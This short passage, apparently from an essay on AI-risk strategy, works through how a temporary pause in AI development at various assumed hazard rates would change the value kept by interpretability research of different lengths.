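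The length of the slowdown affects which research benefits. Suppose h is 10 percent and a two-year pause removes the risk while it lasts, but interpretability research continues. Research that takes nine years then keeps 50 percent of its value instead of 41, and research that takes 25 years keeps 10 percent instead of 8. The slower research still has to be worth five times as much to be an equally good choice. If a lasting agreement instead cut h to 5 percent, it would have to be worth only 2.2 times as much. A short pause is therefore a poor reason to move money towards very slow research, but it could make a large difference to work that is nearly ready. At an h of 30 percent, a two-year pause would raise the value kept by three-year research from 41 to 74 percent.
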